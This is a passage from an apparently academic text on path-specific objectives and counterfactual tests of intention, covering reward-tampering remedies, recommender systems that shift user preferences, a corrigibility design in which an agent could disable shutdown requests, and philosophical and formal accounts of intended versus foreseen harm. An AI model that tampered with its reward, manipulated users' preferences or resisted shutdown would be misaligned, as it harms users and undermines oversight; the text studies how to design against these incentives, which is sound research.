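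In both designs, the baseline changes as the agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues want the imputed value to be independent of the current policy because the standard proofs that training converges require this independence. A changing baseline may also be a poor one, because if the agent already tampers often, a draw from its own policy will often produce a corrupted mechanism.

Farquhar and colleagues place a 2020 method by Krueger and colleagues in the same family. The method trains a population of agents and moves each one to a different environment at every step, so an agent rarely benefits from its own changes. But the agents return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive without removing it.

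### Baselines for reward functions and preferences

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues proposed counterfactual reward functions as a remedy for reward tampering. In Farquhar and colleagues' account, the delicate state is the reward function, and the agent receives its score from the reward function that would exist if a separate baseline policy had run. A related proposal by Armstrong and colleagues uses what would have happened if the agent had taken no actions.

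The choice of baseline can determine what such an agent pursues. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, suppose the baseline policy walks past the user, who then corrects the program. The agent's score always comes from the corrected program, so the agent gathers diamonds and has no reason to avoid the user. If the baseline policy stands still instead, the user doesn't correct the program, and the agent gathers rocks.

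Carey's hypothetical clicks apply the idea to preferences by scoring the real posts using the opinions the user would have had after seeing inert ones. If only the posts could change the user's opinions, this would be the same as using a frozen profile. But friends and news also change them, and hypothetical clicks can reflect those changes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a version for many steps, which it calls "natural shifts reward" and links to Farquhar and colleagues' work. Let θ be a person's state of mind and R_θ the way someone in that state would rate an event. The score is

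Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | no action by the AI) · R_θ(event at time t).

The system chooses the events, but the person who rates them is the one who would have existed without the system.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, and would recover if the system did nothing. If the score holds his starting preferences constant, the system shows him conspiracy theories forever. The natural-shifts score uses those preferences only at the first step. After that, it uses the preferences he would have if he had recovered, so the system stops showing him conspiracy theories.

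This works because the baseline starts only once, at the beginning. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline restarts from the present state at each decision. If the score for the next item uses Bob's present preferences, the system keeps showing him the theories, as it would with an updated constant. A drawback of never restarting the baseline is that, after several years, the system would be choosing posts for the person its user would have been if he had never used it.

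Using natural preferences in the score may also reward influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue poetry, though he would come to dislike the life once he led it. If the assistant's score uses the preferences Derek would have had without it, the assistant motivates him. Its score rises because he takes up the career those preferences favour, not because his preferences change.

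### Baselines as limits, and designs from 2025 and 2026

The opinions a user would have had under inert posts can also serve as a target. Impact measures, which Carey compares with path-specific objectives, penalise the distance between these opinions and the user's real ones. Carey thinks such a penalty is appropriate when the threat comes from outside the recommender, for instance from content creators who push users towards extremism, and the designer wants the recommender to suppress their posts. A path-specific objective gives the recommender no incentive to do this.

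*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses a baseline in this way, with the shifts that would occur under a random recommender as one candidate for safe shifts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits how far a person's expected preferences under the system can be from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. Neither paper replaces the real preferences in the score with the baseline ones.

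*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) avoids needing a substitute value. Its predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so the consequences of its predictions never affect the training signal. The predictor can still model what would happen if someone used its output, but training doesn't reward it for bringing that about.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does impute a value in its method for training agents that might resist changes to their goals. The design lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. It rewards each action with the value the original goal would assign if the agent took that action and refused updates, whether or not the agent actually refuses. Accepting and refusing would therefore earn the same reward, so the design adds a small bonus for accepting. In Hudson's grid world, the direct route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a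 shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. For an agent that scores its plans as if it will refuse any request, the detour to the button only wastes time, so it takes the direct route. If a request comes, the bonus leads the agent to accept it. The imputed value, "updates refused", is the same for every action and requires no baseline policy, which makes this a controlled design.

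## Would the agent still act if the harm did not occur?

Both kinds of imputed value score an action as if it did not produce the harm. Moral philosophers use a similar idea, the counterfactual test, to decide whether a person intended a harm or only foresaw it. They ask whether the person would still have acted had the harm not occurred, all else being equal.

The counterfactual test of intention is mainly used to apply the doctrine of double effect. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm, so a person who did not intend a harm may still have acted wrongly in causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the idea,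 in a discussion of killing in self-defence.

### Two bombers

The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci quotes an influential version by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the raid will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, but after much worry he has concluded that the damage to the enemy's war effort outweighs this harm. Bratman holds that Terror Bomber intends the deaths and that Strategic Bomber only expects them.

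The case fits the payoff table. Acting means dropping the bombs, and Z is 1 if the children die. Suppose that weakening the enemy adds 10 to each pilot's payoff and flying the raid subtracts 1.

| | Children live (Z = 0) | Children die (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Terror Bomber acts | −1 | 9 |
| Terror Bomber refrains | 0 | 10 |
| Strategic Bomber acts | 9 | 9 |
| Strategic Bomber refrains | 0 | 0 |

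Terror Bomber would get 10 if the children died without his raid, since their deaths would frighten the population just as much and he would save the cost of flying. Strategic Bomber gets nothing from their deaths. (One could subtract something for his regret, but as long as the raid remained worthwhile, the result would be the same.)

If the children would die only if the pilot bombed them, both pilots would get 9 for flying and 0 for staying at home, so both would fly. If the children would survive even if he bombed them, Terror Bomber would get −1 for flying and 0 for staying at home, so he would stay at home. Strategic Bomber would still get 9 for flying, so he would still fly. By the counterfactual test, only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

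This does not make Strategic Bomber a better man. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber, too, might have bombed the school to terrorise the population if that had been his only option, but the test concerns the plan a person carried out.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett noticed that the test works only if we are careful about which other beliefs change. He asked whether each pilot would have been less likely to fly had he believed that no civilians would die. If no other belief changes, Terror Bomber still expects the raid to lower morale, so both pilots fly. If every causally related belief changes, neither pilot flies. Strategic Bomber stays home because he thinks any raid that destroys the plant must kill civilians, so he infers that if they survive, the plant will too. The test distinguishes the pilots only if we change their beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not about the causes.

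In a causal model, an intervention that sets Z to 0 removes the terror, which results from the deaths, but the bombs still destroy the plant. Bennett accepted that the counterfactual test separates the two pilots' intentions, but he could not see why such a difference should matter morally.

### Three readings of the question

The phrase "if the harm did not occur" is still ambiguous. It has at least three readings:

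1. No harm happens at all, so Z is 0 whatever the agent does.
2. The action does not cause the harm, but the harm may still happen as it otherwise would, so Z takes the value it would have if the agent refrained.
3. The harm happens whatever the agent does, so causing it is pointless, and Z is 1.

On the third reading, the harm still occurs but the agent has no reason to bring it about, so the reading fits the question's wording only loosely. In path-specific objectives, the first and third readings correspond to setting the mediator to a constant, and the second to setting it to a baseline value.

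To compare them, suppose that if the pilot stays at home, another squadron will kill the same children with probability q.

| Reading | Terror Bomber acts | Terror Bomber refrains | Strategic Bomber acts | Strategic Bomber refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | −1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Harm as it otherwise would happen | 10q − 1 | 10q | 9 | 0 |
| Harm whatever the agent does | 9 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

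All three readings give the same answer for these pilots. The action and the harm do not interact, because the deaths are worth 10 to Terror Bomber whether he flies or not. Flying therefore leaves him worse off by 1 whichever value replaces Z. This means the standard example can't be used to decide which reading is right, and philosophers who use it have had little reason to choose.

But their wording differs. Bennett's question about "no civilian deaths" fits the first reading, although he later speaks of deaths that the raid would cause, which fits the second. The moral philosopher Frances Kamm has also worded the test in two ways. In *Failures of Just War Theory* (2004), she asked the agent to suppose that the evil "would not occur if you acted but all else remained the same". This is the first reading if nobody else would cause the evil. In *Intention and Genocide* (2025), she asks instead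 about an act that would not cause the outcome, which is closer to the second.

The second reading suits her later subject better. In a war, members of an ethnic group may also be dying of hunger or being killed by other forces. To test whether an army intends the deaths its own attacks cause, we should suppose that those attacks do not cause them. Supposing instead that nobody in the group dies from any cause would change much more than the army's contribution.

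The second reading needs a precise description of the harm. Kamm's 2004 article discusses trains taking people to Nazi extermination camps. She argues that if these people were certain to die soon, it would have been permissible to kill them as a means of saving others or ending the war. But if Z records only whether they are dead by the end of the month, it is 1 whether or not there is a bombing raid, and the test cannot detect any interest in killing them, so Z has to record whether they die in the raid.

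### Whether the action would have failed

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff asks a related question about an explosion in 1867. A group of Irish republicans tried to free prisoners from a London jail by blowing a hole in its wall, and the explosion killed people living nearby. A court convicted one of the group, Michael Barrett, of murder. Duff asks whether Barrett's action would have failed if no one had died. It would not have, because Barrett wanted only a hole in the wall, so he did not act with the intention of killing.

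Duff does not conclude that Barrett should have gone free. He distinguishes what a person intends from what they bring about intentionally, and the second category includes expected side effects that count as reasons against the action. If Barrett was sure that people would die, he killed them intentionally and had to answer for it.

The question "Would he still have acted?" compares acting with refraining. Duff's question compares acting when the harm occurs with acting when it does not, so we can answer it using only the top row of a payoff table. If the children survive, the value of acting falls from 9 to −1 for Terror Bomber, whose action has then failed, but stays at 9 for Strategic Bomber.

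Duff's comparison resembles the test for an instrumental control incentive, which also keeps the agent's choice fixed and changes only the mediator. But that incentive is present whether the change raises or lowers utility. If Strategic Bomber regretted the children's deaths, so that his raid was worth 7 to him if they died and 9 if they survived, he would have an instrumental control incentive on their deaths, even though their survival would hardly make the raid a failure.

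### Agents with more than one reason

The two questions can have different answers when an agent has several reasons to act. Suppose a third pilot wants both to destroy the plant and to terrorise the population, and he values the two results additively. The raid is worth 19 to him if the children die and 9 if they live. Staying at home is worth 10 if they die anyway and 0 if they don't. He would still fly if the children were going to survive, which suggests that he did not intend their deaths. But the raid would be worth 10 less to him if they survived, and in Duff's terms his action would have partly failed.

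Kamm's 2025 version treats this pilot similarly. She asks whether the absence of the harm would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to an action that would cause the harm. If the agent would still act without the harm, that doesn't prove the harm was unintended, because other reasons may be enough to support the action.

Kamm applies this to the Genocide Convention, which makes it a crime to commit certain acts with the aim of destroying all or part of a group defined by its nationality, ethnicity, race or religion. Suppose an army's attacks have a real military purpose. Kamm asks whether, if the attacks failed to destroy part of the group, that would be a reason for the army to stop them or replace them with attacks that succeeded in destroying it. If so, the army intends the destruction even though it also has a military aim.

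The best evidence would be a pattern of choices. If commanders repeatedly rejected attacks that were unlikely to destroy the group, and chose others that were likely to destroy it but no more effective militarily, that would reveal the intention. The intention is harder to detect when an army carries on with the same attacks, because outsiders can rarely observe reasons that did not change the decision. Minutes of meetings might help, for example by showing that someone objected to an attack because it had little chance of destroying the group, and that others overruled the objection for military reasons.

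A second bad motive can also make the first hard to detect. Kamm imagines bombings with no military use that prolong a war and so keep its leader in power. The bombings may also be intended to destroy an ethnic group, but the leader's interest in staying in power is enough to explain them.

Kamm does not think intent settles whether an act is a crime. She imagines soldiers who are too lazy to carry out a necessary and proportionate attack until they learn that it will destroy part of an ethnic group. She argues their act is permissible because the facts that justify it are present, although they deserve criticism for their reasons.

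Her weaker question works for the third pilot because his two benefits add together. Di Nucci describes a harder case, in which both pilots have the same goal and beliefs. Both believe that killing the children and destroying the plant will each weaken the enemy, and that neither can happen without the other. Di Nucci asks how one pilot could intend the deaths and the other not.

If either effect alone would weaken the enemy enough, and having both adds nothing, then removing just the deaths or just the damage to the plant still leaves the raid worth 9. Under the test, the pilot therefore intends neither effect, although the pilot would not fly without at least one of them. Any test that uses only the agent's utilities and causal beliefs must also give the same result for Di Nucci's two pilots. If one of them really had settled on killing and the other on destroying the plant, the difference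 would have to lie in their plans.

### People who only need to seem dead

Bennett raised a different problem, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Terror Bomber needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead until it surrenders, but he does not strictly need them to die. As McMahan (1994) puts it in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, his plan would still succeed if the civilians hid in deep shelters and the enemy government learned of their survival only after surrendering. It seems to follow that he does not intend to kill anyone.

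An agent can make the same argument about almost any harm. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone follows an instruction to sneak into a zoo and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He tells the court that he meant to kill a mammal and that it was irrelevant to him that the mammal was human.

Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that the bomber has to make the civilians look dead somehow, and he does this by killing them rather than by using holograms or mind-altering drugs. Their deaths are therefore a means to his end.

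The dispute is about whether the causal model should have an arrow from the deaths to the appearance of death. If the deaths cause the appearance, setting the deaths to zero removes the appearance too, and Terror Bomber does not bomb. If the bombs cause the deaths and the appearance separately, setting the deaths to zero leaves the appearance in place, and he still bombs. The counterfactual test can therefore give opposite answers for the same raid, depending on how someone draws the model.

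Delaney admits that his reply does not cover a case by the philosopher Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if they have. The explosions change the screens directly, so the deaths play no part in causing the surrender. An attacker who bombs the civilians would still bomb them if they were all going to survive, yet most people would call the attack terror bombing.

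One could add a rule that anyone who makes it appear that people are dead, while foreseeing that this will kill them, counts as intending to kill them. Delaney rejects the rule because it redefines intention to give the moral verdict that the doctrine's defenders want. Intention can't explain a moral judgement if what counts as intended depends on that judgement.

Delaney prefers Philippa Foot's older suggestion that a person can't exclude an effect from his intention if it is too close to what he intends. He thinks a rational attacker can't intend to explode nuclear weapons over people without also intending to kill them. He grants that closeness is vague and that nobody has found a precise standard for it, which is why he gives it only two cheers in his title.

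McMahan also thinks that closeness would count too many effects as intended. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say that the defender may intend only to disable the attacker, while foreseeing his death. But killing the attacker is at least as close to disabling him as killing people is to making them seem dead in the bomber's case. McMahan finds this view of the defender plausible, so he doubts that either closeness or Delaney's kind of reply can show that the bomber intends to kill.

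Duff tries to make closeness more exact by suggesting that two effects are inseparable if the intended one cannot occur without the other. A person who drinks a bottle of whisky expects a hangover but does not intend it, because he could drink the whisky and wake up well. But a person who tests a new guillotine on Pat cannot behead Pat without killing them. If Pat survives, the guillotine test has failed. Duff also says that someone who blows up a full airliner for the insurance money intends to kill the passengers, since destroying the plane includes destroying its contents.

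He says he is uncertain about this standard, and some of his cases depend on what the law should forbid. During the Second World War, a Mr Steane made radio broadcasts for the Germans to keep his family out of a concentration camp. He would have made them even if he had thought they would hinder the German war effort. He did not intend to assist the enemy if assisting means actually benefiting it, but he did if broadcasting on the enemy's instructions already counts as assistance. No counterfactual about Steane can settle what "assist" should mean.

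Warren Quinn proposed changing the doctrine instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, an agent needs special justification for deliberately involving people in something that serves the agent's purpose and harms them, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Terror Bomber needs that justification simply because he intends his bombs to hit the civilians. In a causal model, this change amounts to choosing a different mediator, so that Z represents whether the blast hits the civilians.

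McMahan objects that Quinn's principle also covers a summons to jury duty, which deliberately involves someone and restricts her freedom. Quinn therefore limited the principle to acts that would violate a right regardless of intention. But McMahan imagines a man who asks his wealthy uncle to go out and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill the uncle, a one-in-a-million chance. The request violates no right, but it is worse than the same request from someone who just wants the windows closed. The counterfactual test does separate the two requests, because the nephew would have no reason to ask if lightning were impossible.

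### Acting because a harm will occur

Kamm objects that the test sometimes finds an intention where there is none. In her Munitions Grief Case, bombing a military facility will also kill civilians. The community would normally rebuild the facility at once, which would make the raid pointless, but its grief for the dead will prevent this. The attackers would call off the raid if they learned that no civilians would die, so the test implies that they intend the deaths.

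Kamm thinks this conclusion is wrong. The attackers bomb because the deaths will occur, but not in order to bring them about. The bombs achieve the military success by destroying the facility, and the deaths only help sustain that success. She compares them to someone who decides to go on living because he will not be in pain. Freedom from pain is a condition of his decision, but it isn't his purpose in living.

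Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, discusses Kamm's example of a host who wants to give a party for fun, but not if she has to clean up alone. She foresees that her friends will feel indebted and help her clean up. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

Liao accepts the distinction for the party but doubts that it extends to more serious cases. Kamm applies it to a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but a person standing on it will stop the trolley with his body. Kamm argues that the aim is to keep the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and that the person's body only removes a second threat from behind. Liao replies that nobody cares which direction the trolley comes from, so the aim is to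 keep it from hitting the five at all, and hitting the one person is a means to that. The same objection could apply to the raid. If the attackers want the enemy to have no working facility next month, the grief is part of how they achieve that.

The Munitions Grief Case also separates the three readings. Suppose, as before, that success is worth 10 and the raid costs 1.

| | Civilians live (Z = 0) | Civilians die (Z = 1) |
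|---|---|---|
| Bomb the facility | −1 | 9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Grief is useful only if the attackers have destroyed the facility, so the action and the harm interact. If there is no harm, bombing is worth −1 and refraining 0, so the attackers don't bomb. If the civilians die whatever the attackers do, bombing is worth 9, so they bomb. On the second reading, bombing is worth 10q − 1, where q is the chance that the civilians would have died anyway, so the attackers bomb only if q is above 10%. Kamm's own wording therefore leads to the verdict she rejects unless q is high, while the third reading leads to the verdict she wants because it tests whether the attackers have any use for the raid besides producing the deaths.

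The third reading can also give the wrong answer. A hired killer gets 10 if he shoots his victim dead, pays 1 for the trip, and gets nothing if the victim dies some other way. If the victim will die whatever the killer does, the killer still shoots to collect the fee, so the third reading implies that he does not intend the death. His payoffs in the coarse table are the same as those of the attackers, who in Kamm's view do not intend to kill at all, so the table can't distinguish the two cases. A finer variable, which records whether the victim dies by the killer's shot, would correct this.

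In her 2025 article, Kamm repairs the test by adding a second question. Suppose the attackers discover after the raid that it destroyed the facility but killed no civilians. Would they take an extra step to make sure the civilians died, if that step were easy, risk-free and undetectable? If not, Kamm concludes that they did not intend the deaths, even though they would not have carried out the raid unless they expected them.

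An example that Liao used against an earlier version of this idea is still a problem for the newer one. At a party, a guest's mortal enemy, who is fatally allergic to nuts, asks him to pass a tray without knowing that it contains them. The guest passes it, hoping that his enemy will die, but he will not try anything else if the enemy decides not to eat the nuts. He clearly intends to kill. Kamm could answer that he is only avoiding effort or risk, which her newer wording rules out. But he might be unwilling to go beyond a single opportunity, and then the second question would wrongly imply that he does not intend to kill.

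The repair also depends on the kind of agent it is applied to. After a raid that killed no one, an attacker who maximises the utilities in the table would take the extra step, because it would raise his utility from −1 to 9. For a pure maximiser who loses nothing by taking the extra step, Kamm's second question is therefore the same as Duff's comparison of whether acting has higher utility with the harm than without it. By that test, the attacker intends the deaths. The people Kamm has in mind must have some objection to killing that stops them from taking even an extra step that loses them nothing, but does not stop them from carrying out the raid. None of the four utilities in the table represents that objection.

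## Two formal tests: removing the harm and guaranteeing it

Computer scientists have turned the counterfactual test into formulas that need a causal model, a utility function and the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts with a rough version, in which a person intends an outcome if he would not have taken the action had it not affected that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance.

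There are two ways the bomb could have no impact on Rufus. A bomb-proof vest would remove the harm, so that he lives whatever Louis does, and an imminent fatal heart attack would guarantee it, so that he dies whatever Louis does. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb in either case, but for other agents the two suppositions can give opposite answers.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition uses the heart attack. Suppose an agent acts when it could have refrained. Give Z the value it would have if the agent acted, let the agent refrain, and work out the expected utility. The agent intended to affect Z if refraining is now at least as good as acting:

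E[U(refrain, Z(act))] ≥ E[U(act)].

The left side is a nested counterfactual. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses the same notation to extend the definition to models with several agents. Terror Bomber gets 9 from his raid and would get 10 from staying at home if the children were certain to die, so he intends to affect whether they die. Strategic Bomber also gets 9 from his raid, but he would get 0 from staying at home even if the children were certain to die, so he does not intend to affect whether they die.

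An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value the variable ends up taking. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second definition, under which an agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value is possible, and expects no other possible value to be better.

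The answer also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3. Working costs him 1, so the total is 7. If the alternative is no job, guaranteeing him the money would make that alternative worth 5, and guaranteeing his girlfriend's admiration would make it worth 3. Only guaranteeing both, for a total of 8, would make it at least as good as the job, so he intends both. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but pleases his parents instead, for a total of 6, guaranteeing his girlfriend's admiration alone would raise it to 9. He then intends only to impress her, since he would get the money either way. The alternative has the same role as the baseline policy in a natural direct effect, because it determines what counts as given.

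### One outcome, several outcomes, particular circumstances

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition in three steps. The first deals with a single outcome, which an agent intends to cause if guaranteeing it under another action would make that action just as good.

In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to burn down his garage, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

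The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to stop anyone from switching it off, get the beans and operate the machine. It intends each of these steps, because if the result of one were guaranteed, a plan that skipped that step would work just as well. The comparison is with a plan that omits one step, not with doing nothing, because guaranteeing the beans would not produce coffee without the other steps.

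Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, known side effects are unintended even when they are terrible. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the definition to a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance, killing everyone on board. If the deaths were guaranteed whatever he did, he would still choose to blow up the plane over the alternative of going shopping, so he does not intend them. Duff concluded that such a bomber does intend the deaths, because he treated the destruction of the plane and of its passengers as inseparable.

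Ashton keeps the verdict and adds a second category from English law, oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it is confident enough that the effect will follow from the action, or that the effect will follow if the plan succeeds. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends them.

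Ward and colleagues next consider agents who have several reasons for acting. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. They give no numbers, so suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her, the newsletter is worth nothing, and the donation costs 6. Donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 4 and she would still donate, so by the single-outcome definition she intends none of them. If any two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, more than donating.

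The refined definition therefore says that an agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set where guaranteeing the whole set makes the alternative at least as good, but guaranteeing any smaller part of the set does not. Without this second condition, called minimality, every side effect would count as intended, because it could be added to a set that already met the first condition. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a two-outcome set of this kind. The newsletter doesn't, because any set that meets the first condition with it also does so without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition already used both sets and minimality. It uses sets to cover a version of their story in which Louis wants both Rufus and his lunch companion dead, and minimality to cover one in which he wants only Rufus dead and the companion's death is an unfortunate by-product.

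Ward and colleagues say that Alice would keep her money if she received only one of the benefits. This doesn't by itself make sets necessary, because they are needed only when the benefits that remain after one is guaranteed would still outweigh the cost. If the donation cost 9, for example, it would be worth 3 to her, and guaranteeing a single benefit would make keeping the money worth 4, so she would keep it.

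The minimality condition can also exclude too much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which get her a job worth another 10. Studying is therefore worth 19. If the grades are guaranteed, so is the job, and not studying is worth 20. If only the job is guaranteed, not studying is worth 10. The grades therefore satisfy the test on their own, no minimal set contains the job, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get it. They repair this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, which then forms a minimal set with the job. As in the dispute over whether Terror Bomber needs his victims dead or only apparently dead, the result depends on which variables the modeller includes.

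The last step lets intention depend on circumstances. Suppose a spy sends signals that steer enemy submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. He intends a submarine to go east only when the mines are in the east. If his signal is lost and the submarine happens to choose the minefield, he did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he did. Ward and colleagues handle both cases by guaranteeing an outcome only for some values of the background factors and requiring that set of values to be minimal too. Minimality excludes any case that would turn out the same under every policy, because guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing.

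Ward and colleagues' definition corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition of intending to bring about a value. Suppose a recommender earns utility when people watch, and earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot influence whether he falls asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the watching only in cases where the user falls asleep, since that is the best possible outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the watching only in cases where its own choices lead him to watch.

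In Terror Bomber, the correction implies that if another squadron would have killed the same children in one case out of five, the bomber does not intentionally cause their deaths in those cases, even though his bombs kill them. To avoid this awkward result, Z has to record whether the children die in his raid, as it did for Kamm's trains to the extermination camps.

Researchers still use this definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it as the practical question of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In the bomber cases, the philosophers usually asked instead whether the pilot would still fly if the children were not going to die.

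### Removing the outcome

Carey gives the philosophers' question a formula of its own, which he says nobody had studied before. He calls the existing definition additive intent, because it adds control over a variable to the alternative policy, and the new one subtractive intent, because it takes that control away from the chosen policy. Both require the chosen policy to be strictly better than the alternative, E[U(act)] > E[U(refrain)]. Then there is

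- additive intent if E[U(refrain, Z(act))] ≥ E[U(act)],
- subtractive intent if E[U(act, Z(refrain))] ≤ E[U(refrain)].

Z can be one variable or a set of variables. A set must be minimal, and the agent then intends to influence every variable in it. The model represents the agent's beliefs, so an agent can intend consequences that it wrongly believes its action will have.

Carey gives a proof that additive intent is equivalent to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. The equivalence holds when there is a single alternative. With several alternatives, the definitions can differ, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need only one alternative to match the chosen action, while Carey requires the intent to be present relative to every alternative.

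He also proves that both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, which is a directed path from the decision, through Z, to utility. Without such a path, replacing Z(act) with Z(refrain), or the reverse, leaves utility unchanged, so acting stays strictly better than refraining and neither condition holds. If there is such a path, the copying model used to prove the criterion for the incentive also satisfies both conditions, because guaranteeing Z raises refraining's value from 0 to 1, and removing Z lowers acting's value from 1 to 0.

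An objective that cuts every such path therefore rules out both kinds of intent towards Z in the agent that maximises it. But we can't tell from the criterion which actions that agent will choose, or whether an ordinary agent would choose them without intending the harm, because that requires the sizes of the effects.

### Both tests as direct effects

For a single variable, each kind of intent is a condition on one of the direct effects defined earlier. The derivation takes two steps.

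1. The only set smaller than {Z} is the empty set. Removing or guaranteeing nothing leaves acting strictly better than refraining, so the empty set fails both tests, and the minimality condition holds automatically.
2. Each test is now a single inequality. Moving all its terms to one side gives

E[U(act, Z(refrain))] − E[U(refrain)] ≤ 0, which is NDE ≤ 0, for subtractive intent;

E[U(act)] − E[U(refrain, Z(act))] ≤ 0, which is TDE ≤ 0, for additive intent.

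If acting is strictly better than refraining, subtractive intent towards Z alone holds exactly when the natural direct effect is zero or negative, and additive intent holds exactly when the total direct effect is zero or negative.

The question "Would the agent still act without the harm?" corresponds to the natural direct effect, provided that "without the harm" means without the agent's contribution to it. This is the second of the three readings above, in which the harm may still happen from other causes. The guarantee test is close to the third reading, in which the harm happens whatever the agent does, and the two are the same if acting always causes the harm.

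An agent trained with the baseline value of Z prefers acting to refraining exactly when the natural direct effect is positive. Suppose an ordinary agent would act. The trained agent will also act if the ordinary agent would have no subtractive intent towards Z, and will refrain if the ordinary agent would have such intent. The exception is an effect of exactly zero, which the definition counts as intent but which leaves the trained agent indifferent. This correspondence holds only for actions that the ordinary agent would choose. Driving fast has a positive natural direct effect for the delivery robot because the comparison leaves out the crashes, but an ordinary agent would drive slowly, so the test of intent doesn't apply to driving fast.

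The recommender in the original payoff table has a natural direct effect of −0.2, so it has subtractive intent to narrow the user's tastes. Its total direct effect is 3, so it has no additive intent to narrow them. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, applied to tastes alone, the recommender does not intend to narrow the user's tastes, even though it does narrow them and benefits from doing so.

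Without an interaction between the action and the harm, the two effects are equal, and the tests agree about any single variable. If acting makes the harm more likely and the harm makes acting more attractive relative to refraining, as it does here, the natural direct effect is smaller, so subtractive intent can occur without additive intent. If the harm instead makes acting less attractive, the natural direct effect is larger, and additive intent can occur without subtractive intent.

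Each test also relies on a different hypothetical payoff. Ashton worries that these definitions need utilities for impossible situations, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded, and asks whether the utility function then contains hidden causal information. For the recommender, the removal test uses the clicks that polarising posts would get from a user with intact tastes, a situation that never occurs in the model. The guarantee test uses the clicks that ordinary posts get from a user with narrowed tastes, which can be observed whenever tastes narrow on their own.

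Subtractive intent is also closer to an instrumental control incentive, which *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) identifies with a nonzero natural indirect effect. Both keep the chosen policy and change only the mediator. The incentive is present if this changes utility at all, while subtractive intent requires utility to fall to the alternative's level or below. Without its influence on tastes, the recommender would lose 4.8 clicks, more than its advantage of 4.6, so it has both. The pilot who wanted both to destroy the plant and to terrorise the population would lose 10 of his 19 units of utility if the children lived, and would still fly for the remaining 9. He has an instrumental control incentive on the deaths but no subtractive intent towards them alone.

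### When either effect is enough, and when both are needed

A raid with two effects shows that the tests can disagree in either direction. Suppose bombing kills civilians and damages a factory, and neither happens if the attackers refrain. Weakening the enemy is worth 10, and carrying out the raid subtracts 1.

First, let either effect be enough to weaken the enemy, with nothing gained from having both:

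| Either is enough | Civilians live (Z = 0) | Civilians die (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 9 | 9 |
| Refrain | 0 | 10 |

The attackers would still bomb to damage the factory if the civilians were going to live. The natural direct effect is 9 − 0 = 9, so they have no subtractive intent towards the deaths. They would not bomb if the civilians were going to die anyway. The total direct effect is 9 − 10 = −1, so they have additive intent towards the deaths.

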